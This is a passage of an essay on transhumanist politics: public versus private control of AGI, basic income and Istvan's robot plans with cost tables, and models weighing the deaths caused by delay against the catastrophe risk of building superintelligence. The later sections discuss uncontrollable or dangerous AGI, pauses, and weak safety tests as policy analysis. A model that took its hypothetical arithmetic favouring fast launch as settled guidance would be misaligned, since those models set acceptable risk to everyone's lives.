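Ben Goertzel put figures on a similar programme. Goertzel (2015), in *Technoprogressive Political Platform for the USA*, proposed that during the next phase of human development the state should:

1. allow as much individual freedom as it can without seriously endangering society;
2. provide basic support to all humans, and to posthumans once they exist;
3. work towards a good environment for them to live in together;
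4. actively advance science and technology for everyone's benefit.

Goertzel would have doubled the federal budget from about $4 trillion to $8 trillion a year, roughly half of the American economy at the time. Half of the new money would have gone to a National Science and Technology Administration. It would have spent $250 billion a year on each of seven fields, one of which combined AI, robotics and the enhancement of human intelligence. He admitted that the numbers were rough and that he had written somewhat off the cuff.

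He argued that government-funded research had produced most fundamental breakthroughs, while companies were better at turning them into products. He distrusted governments too, but thought voters could reform them more easily than they could reform giant corporations. He also wanted the new agency to let citizens choose some of its research projects directly. This would give people a real say, though they might choose a cancer cure over the less exciting work of checking whether an AI system was safe.

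Goertzel has since focused more on decentralised AGI. In 2017 he helped found SingularityNET, an online marketplace where developers offer AI services and customers pay with a digital token. He hopes AGI could develop from many such services working together on computers with different owners, so that no company or government could seize it. The 2015 platform had already set aside $100 billion a year for more democratic and decentralised forms of exchange, including cryptocurrencies.

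Decentralisation would make an AGI harder for a dictator to capture, but also harder to switch off if it malfunctioned, because nobody would have the authority to stop every computer it ran on. It does not guarantee equality either. If a network gives one vote per token, an investor with 51% of the tokens can outvote a million small holders.

Wood's *Transpolitica Manifesto*, also from 2015, is addressed to politicians of all parties and combines parts of several positions. Wood preferred the proactionary principle and, like libertarians, wanted new treatments approved faster. But he also wanted strong public institutions. He called for guaranteed support for people left without work by automation, and suggested that governments move 20% of their research funding for specific diseases to research on ageing. He said that AGI could be extraordinarily good for humanity or threaten its existence,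 and expected that managing existential risks would involve binding treaties.

Anarchist transhumanists think libertarian and democratic transhumanists are both wrong to keep the state, since any body strong enough to distribute enhancements fairly could also use them to control people. Most of them oppose capitalism for a similar reason. Writers such as William Gillis argue that people should expand their physical freedom through technology and their social freedom by abolishing domination, and that each depends on the other.

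*Peaceful Anarcho-Accelerationism* (2026) describes how a related economy might develop. Communities would build and jointly own automated systems, while also using the automation that capitalists have already paid for. They would begin with a basic income and gradually replace money with direct access to the things people want. For example, a village might own machines that grow its food and make its medicines, and let every resident take what they need.

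This might work for food, but it is much harder to see how it would work for dangerous technology. If one person in a million would use a powerful AI to make a deadly virus, that is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Gillis hopes for a "social singularity", a moral transformation that would make coercion unnecessary, but it would have to reach almost everybody before the technology did.

### The quarrel between Bailey and Hughes

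In a 2005 review of James Hughes's *Citizen Cyborg*, Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, agreed that enhancement is valuable but objected to Hughes's trust in democracy. Bailey argued that majorities may vote to ban technologies that would improve people's lives, and that citizens should no more vote on each other's enhancements than on each other's reading or sex lives. He noted that the European social democracies Hughes admired had already outlawed some reproductive technologies. Germany's 1990 law on embryos, for example, prohibited egg donation even when the donor, the doctor and the patient all agreed.

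Hughes can reply that a democracy has constitutions and courts as well as majority votes, and that these can protect a patient's right to treatment as they protect unpopular religions. Libertarians also need majorities to repeal the German law and keep it repealed. People may be more willing to vote for repeal if they expect to be able to afford the treatment themselves.

Bailey seems to have the better argument about private choices such as memory drugs, because a right that lasts only while the majority benefits from it is not very secure. But Hughes is right that poverty can prevent a choice as effectively as a ban, and Bailey's principle doesn't help someone who may legally buy a treatment that costs ten times her income.

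### When the technology takes billions to build

AGI changes this dispute because hardly anyone could build it alone. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. A person with $50,000 to invest would have one ten-millionth of that sum, so although self-ownership gives her the right to try to build AGI, she would have no realistic chance of competing.

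Recent elections support Bailey's prediction that majorities will restrict technology. Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, reports that ballot measures to curb data centres passed overwhelmingly across the United States in November 2026. The winning candidate for governor of Texas had campaigned for a moratorium. But *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and pollution. The votes therefore resemble decisions about where to put a factory more than a ban on a medicine. Marwick also reports that Michigan voters elected a senator who had promised a public "AI dividend", so the same public that restricts AI may also want to share in it.

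Bailey's principle is therefore a weaker defense of building AGI than of using it. A patient who asks an AGI to design a treatment for her own body is making the kind of private choice he had in mind. But a company that trains a system that may be impossible to control is risking other people's lives, and those people have a fair claim to vote on it.

The evidence on ownership mostly supports Hughes. *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's computing power for AI. Mark Zuckerberg has promised to distribute superintelligence widely and let every person direct it, but Goodman argues that this cannot happen if Meta and a few rivals monopolise the computers. A small company might download a model for free but still have to rent the machines to run it from one of those firms.

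Ownership is concentrated, but no company has a monopoly yet. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and this competition has helped to lower prices. If one of them stopped serving hospitals, the hospitals could switch to another. Spontaneous order still works to that extent, but it might stop working if a company built an AGI that could improve itself, because the first company to do so might get too far ahead for its rivals to catch up.

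AGI might also weaken Hayek's argument for markets, which is that no single mind can gather everybody's knowledge. A system that ran in millions of copies and dealt with most people every day might gather a great deal of it. Some socialists would welcome this as a way to plan an economy well. But if a private company owned the system, its directors could become the central planners whom the Extropians had wanted to avoid. Hayek's argument would still hold in part, because people often discover what they want only when they have to choose, and no system can collect preferences people have not yet formed.

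In IEET's policy agenda, Hughes wrote that fascism was rising and had to be defeated. If he is right, his proposal to make AGI a public utility could put it under the control of a fascist government. Ministers who opposed abortion, for example, could make a state-owned AGI refuse to answer questions about it. Bailey's warning about majorities applies more strongly to AGI than to biotechnology, because a patient can sometimes travel abroad for a banned treatment, but she might have no alternative if there were only one AGI.

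Hughes wants stronger transnational institutions, which might keep one government from controlling everything. He also wants governments to use antitrust law to break up monopolies. A country could apply the same idea to public AI by funding several laboratories and letting private firms compete with them. Each laboratory would have its own board and a legal duty to serve people of all political views. This arrangement would protect the patient better than a single provider would, but it would do less for safety because each additional laboratory is another place where something could go wrong.

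### Whether democracies should allow AGI at all

Most of these proposals assume that somebody will build AGI. In *AGI and Democracy*, a policy brief for Harvard's Ash Center, Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue it at all. They argue that this question must be addressed before AGI exists, because the leading developers are openly trying to build it and expect to succeed within two to five years. If the public does not influence the project now, it may not be able to later.

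A libertarian might reply that free people don't need society to approve their aims. That is a good reply for someone who wants to spend her life studying beetles, but a much weaker one for a project whose supporters expect it to replace most human labour, because other people would have to live with the result whether or not they approved.

Technoprogressives accept that the public should decide whether to build AGI, but public ownership could make it harder to decide against it. IEET includes AGI among the great projects that governments should pursue, alongside reversing ageing and exploring space. A government that had spent $100 billion on its own AGI laboratory, and promised voters an income from it, would struggle to cancel it. Norway's state oil company, for example, has paid for generous public services, which has given Norwegians a reason to keep drilling.

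It is also unclear how a democracy would answer Lazar and Pascal's question. In a general election, voters weigh AGI alongside taxes, schools and other issues, and a vote on a data centre may depend mostly on electricity bills. A referendum would let voters decide on AGI directly, but they would have to judge risks that experts disagree about. One country's decision would not bind others, so voters who rejected AGI might still have to live with one built abroad.

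No country has a law specifically about superintelligence, although politicians and campaigners have proposed such laws in Britain, the European Union and the United States, as Breese reported in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that autumn that his country had already "effectively banned" superintelligence because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and because its copyright law made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models. If he is right, new power stations and a change in copyright law could lift the ban without Parliament debating whether Britain should build a superintelligence.

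## Basic income and household robots as answers to automation

Most people would probably notice AGI first at work, whoever controls it. If machines could do nearly every job more cheaply than people, most adults would lose the wages they live on. The usual transhumanist answer is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of income or work. Zoltan Istvan, who founded the US Transhumanist Party, has campaigned for a UBI under four party labels. In 2025 he also proposed a humanoid robot for every household in California.

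### Four campaigns, four parties

Istvan was not on any state's ballot in 2016. According to a blog post from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, he ran to popularise science rather than to win. He campaigned for a UBI that would not enlarge the government and could replace welfare and Social Security. In an interview with Howard (2016), he said he wanted to phase it in over five or six years because a rushed change might cause a recession.

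He next ran as a Libertarian in the 2018 election for governor of California. In an essay reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with existential risks, he wrote that his Libertarian friends thought only higher taxes could pay for a basic income. He answered that the government could lease out its empty land instead. He called this the Federal Land Dividend, a name he said "sits better with libertarians". In 2020 he challenged Donald Trump for the Republican presidential nomination. He entered another race for governor in April 2025, this time as a Democrat, and left it in February 2026 after deciding he was not competitive enough.

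Istvan continued to support a universal basic income as he changed parties, but he changed how he would fund it. He first told Libertarians that no tax was necessary, then by 2026 wanted to tax robot and AI labour. People in several parties can like the idea of a basic income but, as with enhancement, they divide along left-right lines over who should pay for it.

A less flattering explanation is that Istvan was looking for voters. Elliott (2026) explains in *Stop Doing Stupid Things* that California puts candidates of all parties on one primary ballot, and the top two go through to November. Istvan therefore did not need the Democratic nomination. The party label mainly showed voters whose side he was on, in a state Kamala Harris had won by 20 points. His programme moved left only in places, offering free public college and preschool but also deregulation, more police and facial recognition.

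Established politicians outside the transhumanist movement have since raised the same concern. In *Newsom's populist act*, Kuang (2026) described California governor Gavin Newsom as making AI-driven inequality a theme of his expected presidential run. Newsom opposed a state tax on billionaires but supported a federal one.

### The 2026 proposals

Zoltan Istvan for Governor 2026's *Issues*, the campaign's platform page, forecast that AI and robots would replace half of California's workers by 2030 and almost all workers everywhere soon afterwards. It made two main promises in response:

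- a permanent UBI for every US citizen living legally in California, with work on it to begin on the governor's first day;
- at least one full-sized humanoid robot for every home within four years, free or leased, to cook, clean, do laundry, help with driving, mind children and pets, and "when possible" go to work in its owner's place.

Istvan was open to any method of paying for the UBI. The options he named were taxes on robots and AI that take human jobs, along with government land, resources and cryptocurrency. In an interview with BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, he suggested that a company that replaced a worker with a robot might owe the worker cash or shares.

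His forecast about robots was far too optimistic. His platform included a prediction that manufacturers would produce tens of millions of humanoids during 2026. They had shipped roughly 15,000 worldwide in 2025, so output would have needed to grow more than a thousandfold in a year. His forecast about jobs is harder to dismiss, at least for office work, because AI agents have improved so quickly at freelance projects. But a job usually involves more than separate projects, and the forecast applies to half of California's workers, or about nine million people.

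### What the promises would cost

The platform gives no amount for the UBI. The table assumes $1,000 a month, the figure Istvan used for his federal land plan. It prices the robots at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, the prices 1X announced in October 2025 for its home humanoid, NEO. The population figures are rounded.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| UBI for all adults | 31 million × $12,000 | $372 billion |
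| UBI for adult citizens only | 27 million × $12,000 | $324 billion |
| Robots, bought over four years | 13.5 million households × $20,000 ÷ 4 | $67.5 billion |
| Robots, rented | 13.5 million households × $499 × 12 | $81 billion |
| For comparison: state budget | Newsom's proposal of January 2026 | about $349 billion |

The citizens-only version, which is closest to Istvan's wording, would take 93% of the state budget. Buying the robots as well would bring the total to 112%. These figures leave out administration, repairs and any bulk discount. They also leave out children, who would add about $96 billion if they received the full amount.

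The gross cost makes a UBI look more expensive than it is. A lawyer who received $12,000 and paid $12,000 more in tax would be no worse off, though both sums would pass through the budget. A negative income tax, which the Transpolitica manifesto offered as an alternative, avoids most of these offsetting payments by paying only people below a certain income. The state could also save money on welfare programmes that the UBI replaced, although the federal government pays for much of that welfare and might keep the savings.

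Istvan's robot tax could in principle raise enough money, but only after the mass job losses it is meant to offset. If machines replaced nine million workers, the state would need $36,000 a year for each lost job to fund the citizens-only UBI. The average Californian wage is around $80,000, so a company could pay the tax and still save money by automating. If machines had replaced only 100,000 workers, the tax would have to be $3.2 million a year per job. A governor who wanted to start the UBI on the first day would need another source of money for years.

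A state also has trouble taxing things that can move. For example, an AI system that handles insurance claims for a firm in Fresno can run on computers in Nevada. California also already relies on the industry it would be taxing. Walters (2026) observed in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* that the state's politicians want to be tougher on AI while depending on the proceeds of AI stocks to support the budget.

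### Paying for it with land

The Federal Land Dividend was supposed to avoid taxes altogether. Istvan told Basic Income News (2017) that developing 45 million acres of unused land in California would give each household more than $50,000 a year. Companies would lease the land and return it in the same condition or better, and national parks would be exempt. California has about 13 million households, so the land would have to earn $650 billion a year, or over $14,000 an acre, while American farmers pay about $160 a year to rent an average acre of cropland.

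The national version has the same problem. In *It's Time to Consider the Federal Land Dividend*, a Newsweek essay reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Istvan valued 640 million federal acres and their resources at about $150 trillion. He wrote that leasing 60% of the unused land could pay every American $1,000 a month for decades. Paying 333 million people that much would cost $4 trillion a year. Even if the government leased 60% of all 640 million acres, each leased acre would have to bring in about $10,400 a year.

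Farm rents leave out oil and minerals, which are worth far more than grazing. But the federal government collected only about $16 billion in 2024 from energy and minerals on the lands and waters it manages. That would give each American about $50 a year, roughly 1/250 of what the plan needs.

Istvan conceded to TriplePundit, a business news site, that his numbers were "pretty optimistic" and that putting all the land on the market at once would make prices collapse. He would have started with about 10% of it. He would also have needed the federal government's agreement, because a governor cannot lease out its land.

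*Why Mark Zuckerberg is advocating universal basic income in the US* (Heath, 2017) describes Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend, which pays residents a share of the state's oil wealth. The 2016 payment was $1,022 for the whole year. Alaska has a great deal of oil and fewer than 750,000 people, so it is hard to see how California could pay each resident twelve times as much.

Others would use land differently. Econlib (2016), a free-market economics site, objected that any basic income that could realistically be adopted would greatly increase spending and taxes, and proposed a "Basic Land Guarantee" that would draw on government-owned land. Santens, in *The Land Dividend*, would tax the value of privately owned land regardless of what was built on it, so the owner of a city-centre car park would pay as much as the owner of the tower next door. His plan would raise money where land is expensive,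 while Istvan's relied largely on places that, by his own description, few people ever visit.

### The Transhumanist Party's version

The U.S. Transhumanist Party supports a universal basic income that does not depend on a person's circumstances, occupation, income or wealth, or on the arrival of AGI. The party's Transhumanist Bill of Rights does link the income to automation. Its Article XIX treats the replacement of labour by technology as inevitable and extends the income to all "sentient entities", including digital ones. The American Spectator's *The Transhumanist Bill of Wrongs*, a conservative attack on the document, says that its promises would bankrupt institutions. The objection is strongest for digital minds, because a program that copied itself a million times might be entitled to an income for each copy.

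The Nevada Transhumanist Party makes a more specific proposal, a UBI that would cover survival and "the basic necessities of contemporary civilized life" and replace all existing welfare programmes. Anyone who wasted the money would get no further help from taxpayers. The plan's simplicity is an advantage, since nobody would lose benefits by taking a job. But a disabled man whose care costs $4,000 a month would be much worse off if he got $1,000 in cash instead.

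The party's tax plans would make its UBI hard to pay for, because the main tax left would be the sales tax on purchases from large businesses. Paying $12,000 a year to 267 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year. American consumers spend about $21 trillion a year, and if half of that goes to large businesses, the tax rate would have to be about 30% to fund the UBI alone. Shoppers would then have a strong reason to buy from small firms, and as they did, the rate would have to rise further.

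### A trial of $1,000 a month

The best American evidence on payments of this size comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit that grew out of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Y Combinator originally planned a five-year study (McFarland 2016), but the trial ran for three years, from November 2020, with 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Their household incomes averaged about $30,000. The researchers chose 1,000 at random to receive $1,000 a month without conditions, and gave the rest $50 a month.

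Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues published the first results in 2024. People who received the larger payment spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group, with the biggest increases in food, rent and transport. They worked one to two fewer hours a week and were slightly less likely to have a job. Their incomes, excluding the payments, were $1,500 to $2,000 a year lower, depending on the analysis. Stress and mental health improved in the first year, but these gains had disappeared by the second.

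Opponents of a UBI can point to the lost earnings, and supporters can reply that most people kept working and used the money sensibly. Both points matter for a UBI in today's economy or early in a slow transition, but they matter much less in an economy without jobs, where machines do the work and it makes little difference if people work an hour less.

The participants could also add the $12,000 to their wages. For someone with no prospect of a wage, it would be her whole income, and less than the American poverty line for a person living alone. People who knew the payments would stop after three years also had good reason to keep their careers going.

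With a thousand people receiving extra money, the trial was too small to affect the wider economy, including rents in Dallas, whereas payments to 27 million people might raise rents in California. The money also came from outside the participants' communities, so nobody had to vote for the taxes or decide whether to keep paying when revenue fell.

### Income without ownership

A government can stop a payment more easily than it can confiscate a house. Someone who lives on a basic income depends on the people who own the machines and on the officials who tax them, and she has no labour to withhold if they cut her income. In a democracy her vote is a considerable protection, but the owners would have most of the money for campaigns and could threaten to move elsewhere.

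Many people who accept this objection would share ownership as well as income, as in the technoprogressive case for public ownership. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2021 that if AI automated most jobs, wealth would come increasingly from owning capital. Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism* describes his proposal for a universal dividend funded by taxes on large firms and land. Altman wanted the firms to pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. Mahroum (2018), in *The AI Debate We Need*, discussed giving all residents of a country a right to part of the country's profits, and passing laws to spread shareholding more widely.

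People can still lose an income that comes from shared ownership. Alaskans collectively own their state's fund, yet in 2016 their governor roughly halved the dividend to help close a budget gap. Giving each person shares would make such a cut harder, but people who need cash may sell them. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who ended up owning the factories. Scientific American's *The Case for ‘Universal Property’* supports property that everyone would own equally and nobody could sell. This would prevent sales like Russia's, but a family could not use its share to buy a home.

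Istvan's household robot would be a modest kind of shared ownership if the state gave it away. A family that owned one would keep some ability to cook, clean and care for a grandparent whatever happened to the UBI. The family probably could not live on the income from renting out the robot, because an employer who can rent one elsewhere for $499 a month has no reason to pay much more for theirs. If the family had to lease the robot at the same price, the rent would take about half of a $1,000 basic income. Even a family that owned its robot might still depend on the manufacturer for software updates and repairs.

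## Building AGI sooner or waiting until it is safer

A basic income would help people only if they survived the arrival of AGI. Supporters of the safety-first approach think nobody should build AGI or superintelligence until there is good evidence that people can control it or that it will act well. Other transhumanists would build it as soon as possible and deal with the dangers as they appear.

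The two sides often want the same things, including cures for diseases and an end to ageing. They disagree about whether evidence of safety must come before AGI is built, and about who must provide it. Max More's proactionary principle requires people who want to hold AGI back to make their case, while the safety-first approach requires builders to show that it is safe, much as an aircraft manufacturer must satisfy regulators before a new model carries passengers. The U.S. Transhumanist Party's core ideal of reducing existential risks doesn't settle the disagreement, because supporters of either side could endorse it.

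### Transhumanist origins of AI safety

I. J. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Norbert Wiener had published a similar warning in 1960. Few researchers followed it up, probably because such machines seemed too distant to worry about. Transhumanists were among the first to treat the problem as urgent.

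Bostrom did so in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper in a journal that the World Transhumanist Association published. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could end. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a computer to solve it, killing the person who asked. This happens because its builders gave it one goal and left out everything else they cared about, not because it hates anyone.

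The same paper gives transhumanists a reason to oppose a permanent ban. Bostrom also counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survived but never developed the technologies it needed to fulfil its potential. He recommended speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. A government that took this advice would fund better vaccines before research that made viruses easier to engineer. It would also want reliable ways to control AGI before a more capable machine was built.

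As a teenager in the late 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted the singularity to happen as soon as possible, and in 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute to bring it about. At the time, he assumed that a mind far more intelligent than any human would work out what was right and act on it, so its builders would not need to choose its goals very carefully.

Over the next few years he gave up that assumption and came to see intelligence much as Tegmark does, as skill at reaching goals of any kind. A chess program, for example, can improve without starting to care about its opponent's feelings. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began working on making AI safe and eventually argued against building it.

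In 2025 the best-known opponents of AGI, Yudkowsky and the institute's president Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing centres it needs and on research into better algorithms. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest a transhumanist route to it, in which genetically engineered geniuses could first help humanity prepare.

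The same circles helped the AI companies get started. In 2010, two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met the investor Peter Thiel through the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and he put money into their company.

### The cost of waiting a year

How long to wait depends on how many people would die in the meantime and how much safer AGI would become. A simplified calculation comparing the two assumes that AGI would either let everyone alive when it arrived live for many centuries or cause a catastrophe that killed them all.

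Let *m* be the share of people who die each year, and *p* the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives now. If people build it now, each person has a chance of 1 − *p* of getting the long life. If they wait a year, a share *m* of them die first, while safety work lowers the risk by some amount *d*. The average chance of getting the long life becomes (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*). Waiting is better when

(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > 1 − *p*

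This simplifies to *d* > *m*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*). Because *m* is small, 1 − *m* is close to 1, so waiting is better when *d* is greater than about *m*(1 − *p*).

About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, or 60 million out of 8 billion. If the risk is 20%, then *m*(1 − *p*) is 0.75% × 0.8, or 0.6 percentage points. It would therefore be worth waiting if a year of safety work cut the risk from 20% to 19%, but not if it cut the risk only to 19.7%.

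The same comparison can justify a long wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls each year by a tenth of its level the year before. People would do best to wait ten years, until the risk was about 7%. About 580 million people now alive would die during those years, but on average 6.9 billion would go on to the long life, compared with 6.4 billion if AGI arrived at once.

The calculation leaves out several things that matter:

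- AGI might lengthen life only a little, or only for some people, which would make delay less costly.
- A catastrophe would also take away the ordinary years that people would have had without AGI.
- AGI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, which would make delay more costly.
- Illness and poverty do harm even when they do not kill.
- The calculation gives no weight to people who are not yet born.

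The case for waiting assumes that the risk falls with time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to imagining AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully people build it. If a careful company waited while a careless one caught up, the risk could rise.

Like More's test of proportionality, the formula requires a more precise estimate of the risk than anyone can give. It is more useful for showing that the two sides need to argue about how much safer another year of waiting would make AGI.

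### Counting future generations

The result changes if people who are not yet born also count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible. He concluded this even though he also argued that every year of delay prevents a vast number of good lives, since advanced technology could support enormous numbers of happy people across the part of the universe that humanity can reach.

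Humanity's future could be so long that it would be worth delaying AGI to make it even slightly safer. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future, while one percentage point of extinction risk would shorten it by a hundredth on average, or 10 million years. Cutting the risk by a single point would therefore be worth a delay of about that length.

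No delay could safely last that long, because something else might destroy humanity first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) balances the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers that build up during the wait. Its rule has the same form as the one for people now alive, but uses the yearly chance that humanity dies out from other causes instead of the yearly death rate.

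If that chance were 0.1% and the risk from AGI 20%, waiting another year would be worthwhile whenever it cut the AGI risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. If a year of safety work cut the risk by 0.3 points, someone who counted only people now alive would still build AGI immediately, because 0.3 is below their threshold of 0.6, while someone who counted future generations would wait.

If the risk fell by a tenth each year, the best wait would grow from 10 years to 29, and AGI would arrive when the risk was about 1%. At the present rate, some 1.7 billion people would die in those 29 years. It still surprised Binder how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He also warned that people with a selfish concern for their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk.

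Philosophers disagree about whether these possible lives should count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists, and a person who is never born cannot miss being alive. Many people would still think human extinction worse than the 8 billion deaths alone, because it would also end families, languages and projects they had hoped would continue. But few of them would let everyone now alive die of curable diseases to make a very distant future slightly more likely.

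Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view would have to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone. More than twenty years later, he worked out that case in detail.

### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view throughout. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play stays safe. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds AGI. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

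His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching then increases the average person's remaining life if the chance of survival times 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97%.

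This figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence let people expect only 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. As Bostrom says, the choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it is also unrealistic, because people could launch it later.

He therefore lets the risk fall over time in his second model. The table shows the best waiting times under his formula when the risk falls each year by a constant share of its current level.

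| Risk at the start | Falls by 1% of its level a year | Falls by 10% | Falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress in AI safety can favour an early launch. If the starting risk is 50%, waiting is almost pointless when progress is slow, and only a short wait is needed to remove most of the danger when progress is fast. Moderate progress favours the longest waits.

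One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. That is more than three times the 62 million that his own daily figure implies. The actual rate is lower because most people now alive are young enough to survive the next few years. If AGI carries a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of eight months, while the simpler calculation with the actual death rate gives ten years.

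His assumption is more reasonable over several decades. As people now alive grow older, more of them will die each year, so ten years is probably somewhat too long. But the difference is large enough to change the advice from a brief delay to a substantial one.

Bostrom also argues that people should usually wait longer if they care less about benefits in the distant future, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them now. He argues that they should launch sooner if life after AGI would be much better as well as longer, but be more cautious if, like most people, they would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

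### Fast development and a late pause

A more detailed version of the model separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have a working AGI, because they can then study the system and use it to help them. Rapid progress might last for weeks or months, followed by about a year of good progress and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In the model, the best pause is often a few months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, it is also best to reach AGI sooner than people otherwise would, so that the fast research starts earlier.

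He sums up the idea as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the burst of progress, which he assumes rather than demonstrates, and on people being able to stop at the right moment. A company that had just built AGI might keep going for fear that a rival was a month behind, and an AGI that was already dangerous might act before researchers finished studying it.

Safety tests would help, but probably less than people might hope. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would pass three tests in a row 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 51% of the time. A regulator who saw three passes would therefore learn little about whether the risk was 10% or 20%, though a system with a 95% risk would almost certainly have failed at least one test.

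If a treatment developed without AGI slowed ageing, far fewer people would die while waiting for AGI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch AGI 50 years from now, because fewer people would die during that delay than during a ten-year delay without the treatment. He mentions that weaker AI systems or ordinary medical research could produce such a treatment but does not estimate how likely this is. Transhumanists who worry about AGI therefore have a good reason to fund ageing research now, since longer lives would let more people survive a delay.

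### Who would choose to wait

The best date for AGI varies from person to person, and two people who agree on every fact about AI could still want it decades apart. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year. If the risk from AGI is 20%, then under the simple formula she should wait as long as another year would cut that risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying in the next year should wait only if the risk would fall by more than 4 points.

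Bostrom argues that fairness favours the 80-year-old's interest in building AGI sooner. Many people think public policy should give extra weight to those who are worst off, and the old, sick and poor have less to lose from a gamble on AGI and less time to wait for better odds. One objection is that someone who reaches about 70 has already had a full life. Bostrom replies that people may dislike the idea of very old age only because it now brings illness and loneliness. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

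The surgery comparison becomes weaker once people's interests differ. A heart patient decides about her own operation, and if she dies, her children live on. A company that launched a risky superintelligence would risk everyone's life, including the lives of healthy children and people who had refused. An old man might accept a 20% chance of dying next year for a chance of living for centuries. It does not follow that he may impose the same risk on his granddaughter, who could have waited 20 years for better odds, and Bostrom notes that he might not want to.

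The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says that Bostrom has strongly influenced him, but in *Full speed ahead* he rejected Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Calling the paper accelerationist is partly fair, because Bostrom favours moving quickly towards AGI, but accelerationists would not accept even the late pause he proposes.

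Bostrom also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a preface to the online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explained that he had planned to analyse the interests of future generations too, but had put that off because the text was already long, and might never do it. This is a serious gap for policymakers, because his 2003 argument suggests that including future generations would favour a much longer wait.

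### Three ways to pause

An ideal pause might save lives and a badly designed one might cost them. Bostrom compares three kinds:

- **The leading company waits.** A developer that is ahead of its rivals could spend its lead on extra safety work. This needs no new laws and ends when a rival catches up. But the leading companies are now only a few months apart, so the pause would be short.
- **One government imposes a halt.** This could last longer. If the law exempted national security, though, AI development might move into secret military projects, which would pay more attention to weapons and face less democratic oversight.
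- **Many governments agree on a ban.** This could stop the race between countries. But governments would have to detect cheating, and a system strong enough to do so everywhere might be turned against ordinary people.

Any of the three could also leave computing power unused. If companies stopped training new models for three years while available hardware doubled every year, the first developer to start again could use eight times as much. AI might then improve in a sudden jump, with no weaker systems in between for people to learn from. A pause that also limited new data centres would reduce this danger, but getting governments to agree to it would be harder.

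Transhumanists have particular reason to fear that a temporary halt would become permanent. Bostrom suggests that each generation of leaders might be healthy enough to prefer one more delay. A fixed end date would make this less likely, as would the regular reviews that Max More's principle requires. But an end date would force a decision when the evidence might still be poor, and companies could wait for it to pass.

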